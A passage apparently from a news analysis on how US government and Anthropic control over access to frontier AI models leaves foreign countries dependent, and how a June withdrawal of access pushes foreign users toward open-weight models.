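Countries outside the United States depend on American decisions for access. All nine launch partners that Fortune names are American companies. The June expansion of Glasswing reached more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. Anthropic and the American government review each application for Specialized access together, so a foreign company that wants to test its country's power grid with the least restricted model may need that government's cooperation. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the export-control order, it announced access for "a set of US organizations".

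Conner says it is also unclear whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing new models with other governments. If it does, a smaller country might have to decide whether a model is safe for its banks and hospitals without being able to test it before release. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment includes money for defenders abroad, but OpenAI can decide where that money goes.

The 19 days in June gave foreign customers a practical reason to prefer open-weight models. A ministry that builds its defences on Claude can lose them because of a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. If it downloads a Chinese model instead, the model will be several months behind the frontier, but nobody can switch it off. Each sudden withdrawal makes that choice more attractive, and so moves more of the world's use to models that no company or government can restrict.
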